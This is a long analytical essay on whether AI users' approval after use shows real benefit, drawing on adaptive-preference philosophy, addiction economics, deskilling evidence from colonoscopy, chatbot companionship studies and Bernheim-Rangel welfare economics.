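Several participants worried that they were becoming dependent or losing mental sharpness, and one caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may consist of greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. Greater confidence can be worth having, but a person who feels more capable will approve of the chatbot whether or not she has become more capable, so we can't tell from her approval whether she has.

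### Where users do learn

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only when the situation is regular enough to learn from and the person has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. The same conditions seem to separate AI users' good judgments from their bad ones. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people accurately predicted how long tasks would take them unaided, presumably because all their lives they have done small tasks and seen how long they take.

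Much ordinary AI use meets these conditions. A translator soon learns which language pairs a tool handles badly, and a programmer sees dozens of times a day whether suggested code runs. These users also act on what they learn. A salesman in the study by Beacock and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept getting stuck on a problem, so he switched to DeepSeek and got his answer at once. When thousands of people do this, their choices provide information that evaluators could not easily collect, and developers should not ignore it.

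Users may learn from cases they can check how far to rely on the system in cases they can't. An office worker can compare an assistant's summary of a meeting she attended with her own memory of it. If she has done this carefully for twenty meetings and found one serious omission, she has decent grounds for relying on its summary of a similar meeting she missed. A person asking for advice about a marriage has no such set of easily checked cases. Even the office worker has to keep checking, which she is less likely to do once she trusts the summaries.

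## When use changes users' wants and skills

Suppose the office worker checks enough summaries to know exactly how good her assistant is. Her approval could still rise without any improvement in the assistant, because a year of using it may have changed what she wants from her work or what she can do without help. If she used to take pride in writing a clear report and no longer cares, she is judging the assistant by an easier standard. If she has forgotten how to write one, the assistant looks better because her alternative has got worse. Inferring from her acceptance that the assistant serves her interests assumes that neither change has happened. Such changes can take months to build up and can outlast the system that caused them, unlike the quick adjustment to a new status quo that seems to have followed Stockholm's congestion charge.

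### The fox and the grapes

In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him, even though he seems to lose nothing. Elster calls the fox's preference adaptive, meaning that he formed it by adjusting to the options he had. Satisfying such a preference may be poor evidence that a person's life is going well.

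The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people in severe poverty, who may be content because they have learned to expect little. Nussbaum recounts one of his examples in *Women and Human Development*. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows. Widows were a particularly deprived group in health and nutrition, but an official who relied on these answers would have directed medical help to the widowers instead.

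Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this, and did not consider themselves malnourished, until a government program encouraged them to think about their conditions. Afterwards they grew more discontented even as their lives began to improve, and they protested to the local government to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

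Nussbaum also gives weight to these women being happy with the improvements and not wanting to go back. She trusts this later approval but distrusts their earlier contentment, so she needs a reason besides approval for treating the two differently. She bases the distinction on a list of things she thinks every person should be able to have, such as health and freedom from violence, and treats the women's later approval as additional support for her case.

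An AI companion could satisfy an adaptive preference, meaning one that people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Suppose a man moves to a new city, fails to make friends and spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. After a year, he says that friends are more trouble than they are worth and gives the chatbot the highest rating. If he thinks so because he has given up hope of making friends, his rating reflects an adaptive preference. The chatbot could still be good for him, since it may be the best company he can get at the moment.

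Some philosophers object that dismissing adapted preferences insults people who have adjusted sensibly to their lives. Nussbaum partly agrees. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she doesn't think people go wrong by giving up such dreams. A short adult who no longer hopes to play professional basketball has adjusted much as the fox in the sour grapes fable did, and is probably better off for it. The objection has more force when the people are poor or powerless, because officials who regard their preferences as unreliable have an excuse to ignore them. Officials may also misread those preferences. A woman who puts up with dirty water may want clean water as much as anyone but see no point in complaining.

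LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, sets out a narrower definition from Serene Khader that avoids some of these mistakes. For Khader, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones. The lonely man may well meet all three criteria. The office worker who has stopped caring about well-written reports does not, because people can flourish without writing reports. Most changes in what people want from software are probably too minor to count as adaptive. Robeyns also warns against seeing adaptation where none exists, and cites a 2009 review by David Clark that found only limited evidence for it in developing countries.

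### How the change came about

Khader and Nussbaum need an account of what is good for people. Others have tried to do without one by asking how a person's preference changed. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who knows that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. He calls this character planning and sees nothing wrong with it. The difference might be that she, unlike the fox, is aware of what she is doing.

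Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this can't be quite right, because people form most of their wants without noticing, including the desire for food or sleep. He blames influences that work only while hidden. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes are sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. By contrast, if the office worker has come to like short emails because her assistant writes short ones, she can go on liking them after a colleague points this out.

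Endorsement is another proposed mark of acceptable change. On Colburn's view, a person decides for herself what is valuable if she would endorse her values on reflection and no hidden influence of this kind distorts that reflection. Colburn adds the second condition because endorsement can itself result from bad treatment. He takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes that she had only obedient desires. If her upbringing gave her that wish, her endorsement of obedience is no better evidence that she decided for herself than her obedience would be. John Christman proposed in 1991 that we ask instead whether she would have resisted the process that formed her desires if she had seen what it was doing to her.

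This question is useful for AI because developers often know how their products change people. A developer might make a companion chatbot express sadness whenever its user says goodnight, because it found that this brings people back the next day. A user who learned this might not mind, or she might feel that the developer had tricked her into becoming attached. If most users would feel tricked, the developer shouldn't treat their attachment as a sign that the chatbot is good for them.

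Elster also treated reversibility as a sign that a preference comes from adaptation rather than learning. As Nussbaum explains his view, learned preferences tend to last, whereas someone who prefers the city while in the city and the country while in the country has adapted. But this sign can mislead when people lose skills. If the office worker can no longer write a report by herself, she will go on preferring the assistant in every later job, and her preference will look learned.

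Elster's condition of "freedom to do otherwise" is easier for an employer to apply. If staff can switch the assistant off and still want it, lack of choice hasn't produced the want. But being allowed to switch it off gives little real freedom to a worker who has lost the skill to do the job without it.

### When neither self has authority

A change can pass these tests even if nobody is well placed to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches someone something she could not have learned without it and changes her as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that falling in love can do this by changing whom and what a person cares about, what she plans and how she lives.

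In Paul's best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends already have, and they all say they love their new lives and would never go back. These reports after use are very favorable, but becoming a vampire changed what your friends enjoy and would change what you enjoy, so it isn't clear that their happiness gives you a reason to join them.

In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul describes big decisions of this kind as a current self trying to get the best result for a future self. The current self has never tried the new life, and the future self judges it by values that it gave her. If we always deferred to the future self, Harman's recruit would have to join the army reserves because he would later approve of the obedience he learned there. Always deferring to the current self would let someone without the relevant experience decide, and would count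 against education and parenthood as well as vampirism.

Paul suggests that a person in this position should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out any moral reasons and her practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments through which she understands who she is. For example, a literary translator deciding whether to let AI write her first drafts could ask whether she is curious about working as an editor of AI drafts. She could also ask whether choosing the words herself is what makes her a translator, and enjoying the new arrangement for a year wouldn't answer that question.

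A month of using an email assistant probably changes little about what an office worker values in her job, so her later verdict on the assistant can draw on more experience without relying on new values. Changed values are a more serious problem when someone spends years with an AI companion. A person who starts at age twelve has no earlier adult self whose view we could ask for.

### A habit that is costly to break

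Economists can describe how use changes people without assuming that their underlying tastes change. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy supposed that people have fixed preferences in which past use plays a part. Leaving out other goods, a person's well-being at any time is

u(c, S)

where c is her current use of something and S is her accumulated past use, which grows when she uses it and fades when she doesn't. In a harmful habit, a higher S lowers her well-being (∂u/∂S < 0). A higher S also increases how much she gains from using more now (∂²u/∂c∂S > 0), so the habit makes her worse off and at the same time gives her more reason to continue.

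Suppose the office worker has an 18-month contract, which we can divide into three half-years. Let c be 1 in any half-year when the assistant writes her reports and 0 when she writes them herself. Let S be 1 if she used it in the half-year before, in which case she is out of practice, and 0 otherwise. Her well-being in each half-year is 10 + c − 6S + 3cS, which gives these invented scores:

| | In practice (S = 0) | Out of practice (S = 1) |
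|---|---|---|
| Works without the assistant | 10 | 4 |
| Works with the assistant | 11 | 8 |

If she never uses the assistant, her total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. But she tries it in the first half-year, because 11 is better than 10 and she doesn't foresee the loss of practice. With a year left, she gets 8 + 8 = 16 if she keeps using it, 4 + 10 = 14 if she stops for good, and 4 + 11 = 15 if she stops for half a year and then starts again. She is therefore right to refuse to give it up, even though her total will be 11 + 16 = 27 and she would have been better off never using it.

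Her employer would see her becoming more attached to the assistant. In the first half-year, losing it would have lowered her well-being by 1 point, and now the drop would be 4 points. The payment she would demand for giving it up might therefore roughly quadruple, even though her well-being has fallen from 10 to 8.

The best choice depends on how long she will stay. If she had three more years ahead of her, continuing would give her 6 × 8 = 48, while stopping would give her 4 + 5 × 10 = 54. An employer who asks temporary and permanent staff whether they want to keep the assistant could get different answers for this reason alone.

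Becker and Murphy assumed that users look ahead, know that use today will affect them later, and take up a habit only if it seems worth it overall. They allowed that a stressful event such as a divorce could push someone into a harmful habit, but argued that addicts would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi replied in 2001 that the evidence is equally consistent with people who look ahead but give too much weight to the present, and who keep planning to quit next month. The worker in the example made a simpler mistake because nobody had told her she might lose her skill.

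Past use can also make people better off. Becker and Murphy counted a love of music as a beneficial addiction because people who have listened to a lot of music get more out of it. After a year of using an AI system, someone may have learned which tasks to give it and how to word her requests, which would be a good reason to value it more than she did at first. An employer who knows only that she would miss it more now can't tell whether she has gained a skill or lost one.

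### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using AI to detect adenomas at the end of 2021. After that, experienced doctors did some examinations with AI and others without it, depending on the date.

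In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was 25.3% in the 734 examinations they did with AI.

A doctor who compared her days with and without AI might conclude that AI raised her detection rate by about three points, though a gap of this size could be due to chance. But the rate even with AI was about three points lower than it had been before AI was introduced. If the doctors had lost skill, AI would have seemed helpful partly because they had become worse at working without it.

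It is uncertain whether the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Osmani also thought three months was a very short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. The patients in the two periods may also have differed. Randomized trials have mostly found that AI raises detection while doctors are using it, so lost skill alone doesn't easily explain the lower rate with AI.

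Losing a skill need not be bad for the person who loses it. Few people mind being slow at long division, because they always have a calculator. The loss matters more if the AI is sometimes unavailable, or if the user needs the skill to notice the AI's mistakes. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas will also be worse at noticing when the AI misses one, so her approval of the AI becomes less informative as her skill fades. The main harm falls on her patients, who cannot rate the AI's performance.

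### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can come to want something more while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots that try to befriend their users have a similar effect.

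The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model far weaker than today's best, and trained a steering vector for it, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and ready to claim emotions and experiences, a style the researchers call relationship-seeking. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. They made five versions by varying the vector's strength. In simulated tests, users' requests for a different style hardly changed the steered models' behavior.

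The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions and asked them to talk to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly decided whether each person would discuss personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished the study, and dropout was similar across versions. Most ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100.

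| Measure | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points higher in the first session | Advantage fell to 4 points by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher on average | Rose for all models, slightly faster for relationship-seeking ones |
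| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher on average | Fell for all models, slightly faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Compared after allowing for answers before the study |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference at the end | Compared after allowing for health before the study |

The gap in engagement closed as ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding models more. This supports trusting experienced users. A developer who tested the models for one day would have overestimated how much friendliness appeals to users, and four weeks of use corrected much of that error.

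The stable helpfulness ratings also support that case. People found the friendlier models more engaging but never more helpful, and this didn't change as they got used to the models. At least in this experiment, users who were asked about each could separate how much they enjoyed a system from how useful they found it. They also preferred moderately relationship-seeking models to the most extreme version.

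The evidence on wanting is less clear. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, but mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Saying goodbye for good is naturally sadder than stopping for the weekend, so part of the rise may reflect the final goodbye rather than growing attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less, and 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. However, that 23% includes people from every group, even those with the coldest model, and the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a large one. Wanting here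 meant sadness at the end of the week, and this sadness rose in the final week.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence that the relationship-seeking models caused some of this. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking model than among those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one, or about one extra person in every 23. The difference was about nine points between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

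The relationship-seeking models also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to a model only once, and a month later the friendlier versions had made no clear difference to this inclination. Repeated use of a friendly chatbot therefore seems to have created some of the demand for one. Kirk and colleagues couldn't observe whether people later sought it out, and because they paid participants to talk to the models every weekday, we don't know who would have come back without pay.

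None of this measurably improved people's emotional or social health, which the researchers scored using questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any effect over four weeks was probably small. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier models, but this advantage shrank over time. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Personal conversations may not have harmed them, however, since their health was about the same as that of people in another study who had talked to a model only once. The policy group did better than the people in that study, but the researchers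 had not randomly assigned participants between the two studies.

These results only partly match Becker and Murphy's account of a harmful habit. People using the friendlier models became more interested in AI companionship even as they enjoyed the conversations less over time, but their measured well-being didn't fall. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely harm is the loss of time that people could have spent on something better for them. Ten minutes a day is a small loss, but several hours might leave little time for friends.

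The experiment also gives direct evidence that a system can change the standard by which people judge it. When participants placed their AI on a scale from tool to friend, those with relationship-seeking models put it 14 points closer to "friend", though most people still saw it as more of a tool. The difference appeared by the end of the first week. People expect a tool to get something done, but they can value time with a friend even if it achieves nothing, so two users who both rate a chatbot at 70 may be judging it by different standards.

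### Five weeks with commercial chatbots

Kirk and colleagues controlled how their models behaved, which makes the causes clearer but the setting less natural. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day talking about personal and social matters with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi, a chatbot designed for conversation. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual.

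Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the group that talked to a chatbot daily and by 28% in the comparison group. Attachment was low to begin with, so the absolute increases were smaller than these percentages suggest. By the end, 36 of the 89 daily users agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot. Satisfaction rose by 18% in the daily group and by 7% in the comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about dependence, which included questions on excessive use and loss of control.

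This could be good news, since people became fonder of the chatbots and more satisfied without becoming dependent on them. Many also seem to have learned something. Of the 59 daily users who came to see their chatbot as more empathetic and found that its emotional intelligence met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or none. But a third of the daily users agreed that AI was now a primary source of mental health and emotional support for them, compared with 8% of the others. Whether that is good for them depends on what, if anything, the chatbot replaced, such as a therapist or a friend.

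The study can't settle much by itself. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and people who disliked the daily conversations may have been the most likely to leave. The daily users also began less satisfied with AI than the comparison group, which left them more room to improve, but they were still more satisfied after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point. Chandra and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they tested many outcomes. The estimated difference in attachment is very imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 percentage points, and a true difference near the bottom of that range would hardly matter.

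The finding on dependence may not hold for everyone, either. Among the daily users, those who had already used AI more than once a week before the study had a larger rise in withdrawal (missing the AI when they can't use it) but a smaller rise in attachment than those who were newer to AI. This result comes from a small subgroup, but it resembles Kirk and colleagues' finding that people can miss a chatbot more without growing fonder of it.

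## How welfare economics treats conflicting judgments before and after use

When use changes what people want, they may reject a system at first and later insist on keeping it, and be sincere both times. An employer who wants to do right by the office worker then has to decide which of her judgments to follow. Economists often meet this problem because they usually measure welfare by what people choose. If someone picks an apple when she could have had a pear, an economist infers that she is better off with the apple. This practice, called revealed preference, works well as long as all her choices fit one stable ranking, regardless of when or how she is offered the fruit.

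Suppose the office worker chose in September to work without the assistant. Her employer gave it to her anyway, and in October she chose to keep it. Taken at face value, the two choices imply opposite conclusions about whether she is better off with the assistant.

### A ranking that allows for conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to keep choice as the guide to welfare even when choices conflict. They first describe each choice situation as a pair, (X, d), where X is the set of options and d, the ancillary condition, is anything else that might affect the person's choice but that someone choosing on her behalf would ignore. Examples of ancillary conditions are when she chooses, which option is the status quo, and a number she happened to see beforehand.

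The analyst then decides which choice situations to use as guidance, and these make up the welfare-relevant domain, G. An analyst might exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the person choosing.

Finally, let C(X, d) be the options that the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if

y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

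x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when she could have had x. In simple cases, this is like asking her to choose under every condition and calling x better only if she always picks x.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so an employer who makes one improvement after another can't end up back at the start. If someone chose an option within the domain, P* never ranks another option available to her at the time above it. Of all the rankings with this property, P* compares the most pairs of options, but it can still leave many pairs unranked. A shopper may buy strawberry jam when the shelf has only two flavors and buy nothing when it has thirty. She chose each option when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other.

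### September and October

The office worker can work with the assistant or without it, and d is the month in which she chooses. If both of her choices count, P* ranks neither option above the other.

A defender of acceptance after use would drop the September choice because the user had never tried the assistant. P* then ranks working with the assistant above working without it. A critic would drop the October choice because by then the assistant was the status quo, her colleagues praised it and she had got used to it. This reverses the P* ranking.

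Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar case, in which someone picks x over y at the time but would have picked y over x a day earlier. Some economists trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet set in, while others trust the later one because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

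The employer can't settle the conflict by asking the worker which judgment to trust, because she has to answer either before she has used the assistant or after she has got used to it. Her answer is therefore one more choice made under one of the two conditions, and asking her which of her answers to trust would raise the same problem again.

She may not have faced the same options in both months, though. Bernheim and Rangel include the information available to a person in X, not in d. If nobody could tell the worker in September how good the assistant was, she turned down a gamble on an unknown product. That doesn't contradict her October choice to keep a product she knew to be good, just as someone can sensibly refuse to buy a lottery ticket and still keep the winnings from one a friend gives her. This is probably welfare economics' best argument for trusting acceptance after use.

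The option of writing without the assistant may also have changed. If her writing has got worse since September, she may be right to keep the assistant now, even if she would have been better off never using it.

The worker's judgments before and after use conflict only if she had good information about the assistant in September and could still do her job without it in October. Either condition is hard to confirm, so answers to before-and-after surveys will often seem to conflict directly when they are about different options.

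### Putting a price on the conflict

When a user's choices before and after use conflict, sums of money can still set bounds on what the assistant is worth to her. Suppose that in September the worker would have paid at most $5 a month for the assistant, and that in October she wants at least $30 a month to give it up. In both months, she prefers the assistant to any sum below $5 and prefers any sum above $30 to the assistant. For sums between $5 and $30, she prefers the money in September and the assistant in October. If both months' choices count, the assistant is worth between $5 and $30 a month to her.

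A range of values can be enough to decide whether a license is worth buying. If it costs $3 a month, the worker benefits by more than it costs, and if it costs $40, she doesn't. At $15, the answer depends on which judgment is used. An employer who dropped the September judgment would value the assistant at $30, and one who dropped the October judgment would value it at $5. The endowment effect, which makes owners ask for more than they would have paid, may explain part of the gap. Reporting only the $30 therefore assumes that her October judgment is the correct one.

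Bernheim and Rangel also show that the range narrows as the conflict between judgments shrinks. If the worker had said $28 and $30, an employer could ignore the inconsistency and use ordinary methods. They prove that changing only the ancillary condition never produces a clear gain or loss. Suppose the employer runs a campaign that makes staff fonder of the assistant but doesn't change the assistant, the information available or anyone's other options. Even if approval doubles, the range for the campaign's benefit will include zero.

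### Which judgments to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel would leave a choice out of welfare analysis mainly when there is evidence that the person misperceived her options. In their example, someone picks x when another person describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the first choice, whether or not we think x is a wise thing to want.

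In 2016 Bernheim argued that we should defer to people's direct judgments about ends, but to their indirect judgments about means only when those are correctly informed. He also rejects the idea that people have "true preferences" in their heads. On this view, a person weighs the many parts of her experience only when she has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the context. The office worker might have given more weight to writing in her own words in September, and more to leaving on time in October. If she was correctly informed in both months, both judgments count.

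Bernheim considers a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would choose differently if she understood them. Wishing she had chosen differently isn't enough. In one example, Norma picks the yellow box and finds pears in it. If she says only that she wishes she had picked the red box, her tastes may have changed. She has identified a mistake if she says she forgot that the yellow box held pears. Bernheim warns that relying on regret favors the later judgment over the earlier one for no good reason.

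The same goes for being glad. Here are some things the office worker might say after a month, sorted by Bernheim's test:

| What she says | Kind of judgment | Should her employer defer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather be less tired at the end of the day than finish sooner" | About ends | Yes |
| "I want to keep it because it saves me half an hour a day" | About means | Only if it saves her roughly that much |
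| "It gave me good advice about my sister, so I'll ask it again" | About means | Only if she understands how readily it takes her side |
| "I'm glad I took it up" | Unclear | Not until she explains why |
| "I said no because I thought it sent my drafts to my manager, and it doesn't" | Corrects an earlier judgment about means | Yes, and her first refusal no longer counts if the correct information was available then |

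The second row would have applied to many of METR's developers, who wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. But using AI wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some found that working with it took less effort. METR could have checked by showing the developers their results and asking whether they still wanted to use AI.

Correcting a belief can also narrow the range of values. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma is willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays her $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she actually passed 90%. Once somebody reminds her, she is willing to pay $80. If she has no other relevant facts wrong, only the $80 valuation counts.

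The employer could do the same with the assistant. Suppose the worker wants $30 because she thinks it saves her half an hour a day. After seeing records that it saves ten minutes, she wants only $18. Suppose also that she said $5 in September because she overestimated how often the assistant makes errors, and that she would have said $12 if she had taken in the error rates her employer had published. Correcting both mistakes narrows the range from $5–$30 to $12–$18. The assistant is now clearly worth a $10 license and clearly not worth a $20 one, but her informed judgments still conflict about a $15 one.

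Teaching people facts doesn't guarantee that they will use them well. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education that he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. Participants put a price on two kinds of investment that paid the same amount. For example, one promised that $10 would grow by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other promised $24. Anyone who understands compound interest should value the two about equally, so the gap between a person's two prices measures the mistake. After a lesson, participants knew more and reported using what they had learned. On average, their valuations of the compound-interest investments also moved in the right direction. Yet their decisions were no better overall, because they were responding to the motivational parts of the lesson and changed their valuations indiscriminately. Workers trained on an AI assistant might likewise know more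 about it, feel well informed and value it more highly without becoming better judges of what it does for them.

### Two objections

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that Bernheim's distinction protects fewer choices than it seems. People rarely want apples for their own sake. They want something that tastes good or keeps them healthy, and they may want that for the sake of a good afternoon or a good life. If only these final aims count as ends, nearly every real choice is about means and is open to question by an outsider. The worker may want to be less tired so that she can enjoy her evenings. If she then spends them answering more email, an employer could overrule her while still deferring to her ends.

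Sunstein also distinguishes predicting what you will like from knowing what you like while you are having it. People may be much better at the second. This supports the October judgment on questions such as whether drafting emails with the assistant is pleasant, but not on how much time the assistant saves or whether the worker's skills are fading.

Sunstein proposes a working presumption in place of Bernheim's rule. Outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of her own well-being if she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias, but strong evidence that her choice makes her life go worse can override the presumption. For example, if her choices lead to serious illness or an early death, and what she gets in return isn't nearly enough on any plausible view of welfare, a regulator needn't accept them just because she understood the risk. Bernheim would call some of these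 cases differences of opinion about what makes a good life. The two positions will rarely lead to different conclusions about an email assistant, but they might about an AI companion if an informed user gave up all human company for it and said that was the life he wanted.

The second objection is that a person can choose consistently and still choose badly. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give the example of a man deciding whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 to his well-being, but being drunk takes away 2. When he decides, he ignores the fact that drinking will make him drunk. Whether he is sober or drunk, a drink looks like a gain of 1, so he always chooses it. He ends up at −1, when not drinking would have left him at 0.

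The drinker's choices never conflict, so if they all count, P* ranks drinking above not drinking. An office worker who welcomed the assistant in September and still wanted it in October could make the same mistake by ignoring its effect on her skills. Bernheim could reply that the drinker misunderstands the consequences of his choice, which is a reason to exclude it. That seems right, but it means an employer has to check for misunderstanding even when people's judgments before and after use agree.

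### Why people keep a default

So far, which choices the analyst counts has made a large difference. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) examines how large this difference is in practice. New employees tend to keep whatever savings rate their employer sets, and economists disagree about why. Changing the rate may take real effort, or employees may put it off or pay no attention to it. The default may also act as an anchor, pulling employees' idea of a sensible rate toward it.

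Bernheim and colleagues fitted models of these explanations to data from three companies that had changed their default rates. Effort alone could account for how many people kept the default only if the 60% of workers who found opting out costly acted as if it cost them more than $3,200 on average, for someone earning $40,000 a year. That is absurd, because hardly anyone would turn down even $100 to avoid filling in a form. With anchoring added, the average fell to $54, and the researchers consider anchoring the most plausible explanation.

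The best default depends on why people keep it. If they procrastinate or don't pay attention, the best rate at all three companies was 6% of pay, the highest contribution that the employer would match. Many employees wanted to save exactly that much, so a 6% default spared them the trouble of changing it. A default of zero would have cost workers between 0.3% and 2.3% of their earnings, depending on the company and on how one counts the effort of opting out.

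If anchoring is the explanation, one option is to judge each default by what people would choose without an anchor, for example if they had to pick a contribution rate before starting work. By that standard, the default made little difference to workers overall, but higher contributions cost employers and the government money, so the best default was zero. If choices under every anchor count, the defaults are nearly tied. In the simplest version of the model, where opting out takes no effort, no default is clearly better than any other, because people come to favor rates near the one they start at, whether that is 3% or 10%.

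Bernheim and colleagues also found that, under the procrastination model, it hardly mattered whether they counted the apparent cost of opting out in full or almost ignored it. Most of the people who opted out found it easy, so the cost was small either way. Analysts who disagree about which choices count can therefore sometimes still recommend the same policy.

The results also bear on a common defense of AI features that are on by default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested that employers should choose the savings default that the fewest people would opt out of. Mozilla could make the same case for its AI features, since few Firefox users turned any of them off. Bernheim and colleagues found the rule reasonable for procrastination and inattention, with small losses when it missed the best default, but they also showed that it can in principle go badly wrong. Opt-out rates mostly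 reflect the people who find opting out easy, and who therefore lose the least from a bad default. The people who would lose the most, such as Firefox users who dislike the AI features but can't find the setting, hardly affect the rate. And if the default changes what people want, a low opt-out rate is partly a result of the default.

### Adding up the moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted to measure welfare by how life feels rather than by what people choose. In 1997, Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome gets when a person chooses, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. Total experienced utility would be the sum over time of measurements of how a person feels from moment to moment.

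On this view, whether the worker is better off depends on how she feels from moment to moment, not on her September choice or her October rating. To measure this, her employer would prompt her at random moments to say how she feels, both with the assistant and without it, and compare the totals. Her rating after a month relies on memory, which can misrepresent the experience. In 1993 Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. The worker might similarly forget three irritating weeks with her assistant if the fourth went well.

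Bernheim doubts that reports of happiness can replace choice as a measure of welfare. Someone at a party may say that wine would make her happier than soda, then choose soda because she is driving home. She cares about things that the question about happiness left out, so her choice isn't a mistake. Sunstein agrees that people can reasonably choose a more meaningful life even if it makes them sadder or more anxious.

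People also change how they use a rating scale. Patients who have had a colostomy, an operation that reroutes waste through an opening in the abdomen, say they are about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that they now rate their days against a new idea of normal. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and James Andreoni, few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but many rated earlier times in their lives that low. People may be reluctant to admit that they are unhappy now.

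Bernheim still considers ratings useful for predicting what people would choose if they were well informed. An analyst could combine the worker's 8 out of 10 with her other answers, and even with measurements such as her heart rate, to estimate whether she would pay for the assistant if she knew exactly what it did. This method allows for users who give the same rating but would choose differently. The analyst also doesn't have to decide whether a survey should say "satisfied" or "happy".

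### Judged by themselves, but when?

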